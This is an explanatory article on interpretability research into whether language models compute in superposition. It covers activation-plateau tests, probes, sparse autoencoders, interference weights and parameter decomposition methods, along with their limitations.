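Language models are more sensitive along some feature directions than along mixtures of them, as computation in superposition requires. So far, this is only indirect evidence that they compute this way. Researchers can't count the functions a language model computes, because nobody has a list of its features, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested for a side effect of such computation instead.

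### A test based on small pushes

In Hänni and colleagues' deep circuits, error correction removes small amounts of interference and keeps the real features. A model that works this way should react more to a push along one feature's direction than to an equally large push that mixes two features. The mixture contains less of each feature, so it is harder to distinguish from interference.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ran short prompts through a model and rotated the activation vector at an early layer toward a chosen direction, keeping its length the same. They then measured how far the activations near the end of the model moved. Small rotations had almost no effect. Researchers call this flat region an activation plateau, and the test compares how far one has to rotate the vector toward different directions to leave it.

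A single number, p, summarizes the comparison. If two directions are scaled so that a push of size 1 along either one just leaves the plateau, a combined push of x along the first and y along the second leaves it when x^p + y^p reaches 1. At p = 2 the boundary is a circle, so a mixture requires the same size of push as a single direction, and neither direction is special. Above 2 the boundary bulges outward, and an equal mixture requires a push of size 2^(1/2 − 1/p), which at p = 3 is 12% more than a single direction requires. If each direction had a completely separate threshold, p would be infinite and the mixture would require 41% more.

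A model with p = 2 could not correct errors for features in superposition. Its response would depend on a weighted sum of squares described by a single d-by-d matrix, which cannot favor more than d separate directions. A mixture of two very sensitive features could also produce a stronger response than a third, less sensitive feature.

The main experiment used Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. One set of candidate features came from contrasting prompts. For example, the average difference in activations between sentences like "He ran home" and "She ran home" gives a direction for gender. The researchers built 33 such directions, for concepts such as wealth and verb tense, and for natural and programming languages. They took other candidates from a sparse autoencoder and from a search for directions that most change later activations, and they also tested three kinds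 of control.

| Directions | Mean p (95% interval) | Extra push for an equal mixture, at the mean p |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting prompts | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 6.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 4.3% |
| Search for sensitivity | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 3.3% |
| Control: differences between unrelated prompts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 0.8% |
| Control: directions of greatest variance | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 0.5% |
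| Control: random directions | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 0.5% |

The directions from contrasting prompts clearly differ from the controls. The control built from unrelated prompts is the most useful because it also averages differences between real activations and lacks only the shared concept. The evidence for the directions found by searching is much weaker, because their interval starts at 2.01 and overlaps with the intervals of all three controls.

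The result for contrasting prompts held in five other open models, the smallest with 1.7 billion parameters. It also held when the researchers changed the layer, the source of the prompts or the way they measured the response, with the mean always between 2.24 and 2.63. When they gradually rotated the directions away from the concepts, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. None of the six models has more than 9 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show whether much larger models behave the same way.

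To check the method on known features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used a toy network that uses 1,024 neurons to remove noise from between 4,096 and 16,384 features. p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true feature directions, but between 2.3 and 2.6 for imperfect directions that had an overlap of about 0.8 with the true ones. The researchers therefore suspect that the true features of language models have a higher p than they measured. However, the toy network differs a lot from a language model because it has random weights with only two tuned scaling factors, and an unusual activation function.

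### What else could explain the result

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim discuss two other explanations for the plateaus. Training may make models robust to small disturbances for reasons unrelated to superposition. Alternatively, a model's normal activations may lie on a manifold, a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the full space, and later layers may move disturbed activations back onto it. The difference between concept directions and controls remains under either explanation, but the second could account for it without fixed feature directions.

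A direction with a high p isn't necessarily a feature either. In preliminary experiments, the researchers searched for directions that maximize p and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. They tentatively conclude that a p above 2 is necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

The number of directions is a bigger problem for the link to computation in superposition. A model could give each of 33 concepts its own neurons with their own thresholds, and p would then be above 2 along those directions even though no concepts shared neurons. The argument against p = 2 works only if the model favors more directions than it has dimensions, and 33 is far fewer. The experiment is evidence against the idea that models treat all directions in activation space alike, but the storage view doesn't need that idea and is compatible with later layers responding specially to a few important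 concepts.

### Readable features and used features

Even a complete list of the features that researchers can read from a model would not show which ones the model uses. Researchers usually read features with a probe, which they fit to labelled examples. A successful probe shows only that the information is present. Hänni and colleagues proved that a layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of sparse features readable. A probe could therefore find these ANDs even though no later layer has learned to use them.

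This offers an explanation for why Marks (2024) found that probes could recover the XOR of arbitrary pairs of features from language models' activations, even though a model has no obvious use for most of these combinations. An XOR is a weighted sum of two features and their AND, so a probe can read it wherever those three are readable. We would therefore expect this result even from a model that uses none of the XORs. Newgas suggests a similar reading of the trained universal AND network, in which a weighted sum can approximate any logical function of sparse on/off features if their directions are sufficiently random.

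Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness, because the standard kind learns to reconstruct activations whether or not the model uses what they contain. Shi and colleagues describe a standard autoencoder that devoted 593 features to the region around one high-variance direction, even though disrupting that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. A version trained to preserve the output and later activations devoted only two features to the same region.

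Autoencoders may not need learned directions to score well. In another experiment that Shi and colleagues review, researchers froze an autoencoder's directions at random values or kept them close to their random starting points. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on an automated test of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. This makes the score weak evidence that the features are meaningful, though it doesn't show that they are meaningless, because other parts of the autoencoders still learned.

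A failed probe can also mislead. When two rare features share one dimension, as in the earlier example, a linear readout recovers them poorly even though a ReLU recovers both.

### Why single neurons and single weights mislead

If a layer computes in superposition, its neurons are the wrong units for explaining it. In the earlier example with 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, each neuron connects to about 100 inputs, so it contributes to about 4,950 ANDs. Looking at the inputs that activate it most would turn up many unrelated pairs. Removing the neuron would also reveal little, because each AND is read off by averaging about 100 neurons, and losing one would change the result by only about 1%.

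Neurons are also awkward units of analysis in real language models. Shi and colleagues report that, in an experiment on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small open model, about 1,500 neurons accounted for half of the model's behaviour. About 100 autoencoder features accounted for most of it, but only with the help of the part of the activations that the autoencoders failed to reconstruct. The comparison doesn't prove computation in superposition, because a model can also spread perpendicular features across many neurons.

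Even when researchers find the right features, the weights between those features still contain interference. Researchers measure the connection from one feature to another by projecting the weight matrix onto the two features' directions. When feature directions overlap, the result also includes small contributions from the other connections.

For example, suppose a layer connects each of 100,000 input features to its own output feature with a strength of 1, and both sets of features have random directions in 1,000 dimensions. Ignoring the nonlinearity, each real connection adds about 0.001, with a random sign, to the measured weight between an unrelated input and output. These 100,000 contributions typically add up to about 0.3 in size. There are 10 billion possible input-output pairs, so about 16 million unrelated pairs would have a measured weight larger than 1 in size, compared with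 100,000 real connections.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these weights interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. Shi and colleagues explain that the toy models in that report produced a similar spread of weights to a one-layer language model. For one feature of the language model, the real connections and the interference weights overlapped in size, so no size cut-off could separate them. Olah and colleagues describe the report as low-confidence.

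*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) provides some evidence that interference weights aren't useful. Researchers ranked the weights between features in a close copy of the toy model by importance and set the lowest-ranked ones to zero. With the best ranking, the loss fell below that of the original model. But a different method was better at finding the weights known to be important, so a lower loss doesn't guarantee that a ranking has found the real connections.

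Interference can sometimes be useful, however. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features tend to occur together, a network can arrange their directions so that the overlap strengthens the signal, so deleting every weight that looks like leakage could remove something the model relies on. Treating interference as noise is most justified for rare, unrelated features, which are also the ones that networks have most reason to compute in superposition.

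### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition tries to avoid these problems by splitting the weights themselves into components. The components must add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and the model should need as few as possible on any one input. If a layer computes in superposition, the method must be able to find more functions than the layer has neurons.

Braun and colleagues tried the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, on the compressed computation model. Each component was as large as the whole network, so the method took a great deal of compute. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced these components with rank-one matrices, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. A second network predicts how much each component matters on a given input, on a scale from 0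 to 1. During training, the method multiplies each component by a random number between that prediction and 1, and the model's output must stay the same. A component that scores 0 must therefore be removable, wholly or partly, together with any others that don't matter.

Some critics object that such a method can return no more components than the matrix has rows or columns, whichever is larger. If so, it could not explain a layer with 100 inputs and 200 neurons that computed 500 functions. Defenders reply that the method has no such limit, because any number of rank-one matrices can add up to a given matrix, and the requirement that few of them matter on each input helps to choose among the possible sums. One defender reports going well past the supposed limit on a matrix from a tiny language model, but calls the result very preliminary. In the compressed computation model, whose input weights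 take 1,000 numbers to 50 neurons, the method found 100 components, one for each feature. That is twice the number of neurons, but too few to test the supposed limit, which would be 1,000 for this matrix.

Critics also point out that the method did not split that model's output weights into parts. Defenders say they would expect this, because writing each result back through separate output weights would add a lot of noise, and a single linear map for all the results works better. Still, the compressed computation model is a poor test, since it probably doesn't compute in superposition. The network trained with fourth-power loss would be a better test, because researchers already know most of its mechanism.

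Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a newer version to a whole four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 components, and 9,972 remained in use. The number in use hardly changed in runs that allowed between half and four times as many components, so the allowance wasn't what limited it.

That is fewer than the model's 12,288 MLP neurons, even though the count includes the attention layers, which move information between tokens. The second layer's MLP has 3,072 neurons but only 462 components. These counts are only tentative support for the storage view, because they leave out components whose average importance is below one in a million, and computation in superposition is most attractive for features that rare. The decomposition is also incomplete. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the components that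 the method marked as important, the model performed about as well as it had after 8 to 12% of its training, so many rare functions could be missing.

The method can also merge functions that share neurons. In one toy construction, layers of 21 neurons run 64 small circuits, and groups of eight circuits share the same input or output neurons. The eight rank-one matrices in a group add up to another rank-one matrix. Since only one circuit is active at a time, separating these matrices doesn't reduce the number of active components, so minimizing that number alone can leave them merged. The newer version therefore also penalizes components that the model needs often.

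Deciding when a decomposition has failed is harder. The newer version searches for the most damaging way to remove components that supposedly don't matter, and after 320 steps it found removals that changed the output drastically. That may reveal a flaw in the decomposition, but a perfect decomposition of a network that computes in superposition would also fail a sufficiently strict test, because inactive circuits add small errors that normally cancel, and the search can remove the negative errors and keep the positive ones. Bushnaq and colleagues limit this effect by making the search use the same removals across many inputs, but they don't know how much robustness to demand.

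### Showing that a model uses a feature

To show that a model uses a feature it has computed, researchers have to change that feature and measure the effect downstream. For example, if a language model uses the AND of "Michael" and "Jordan" to recall a sport, removing the AND should make "basketball" less likely. The intervention must leave both names readable, because removing either name would make "basketball" less likely whether or not the model used their AND. It should also leave the model's answers about Michael Phelps unchanged.

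Bushnaq and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on attention. They suspected that one component of a weight matrix in the second layer helped the model attend to recent tokens. When they removed the matrix's components one at a time, only removing this one greatly reduced attention to recent tokens across several attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer. This connects the component to a specific effect, but it doesn't test a function that an MLP computes in superposition.

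Interventions need controls as well, because pushing activations in almost any direction will change the output if the push is large enough. In one test that Shi and colleagues review, researchers edited autoencoder features to change particular facts in a model's output. Autoencoders with random or nearly random directions scored 0.73, and fully trained ones scored 0.72. In a narrower test, where editing a few features had to reproduce the effect of changing a name in the prompt, random directions did much worse than trained ones.
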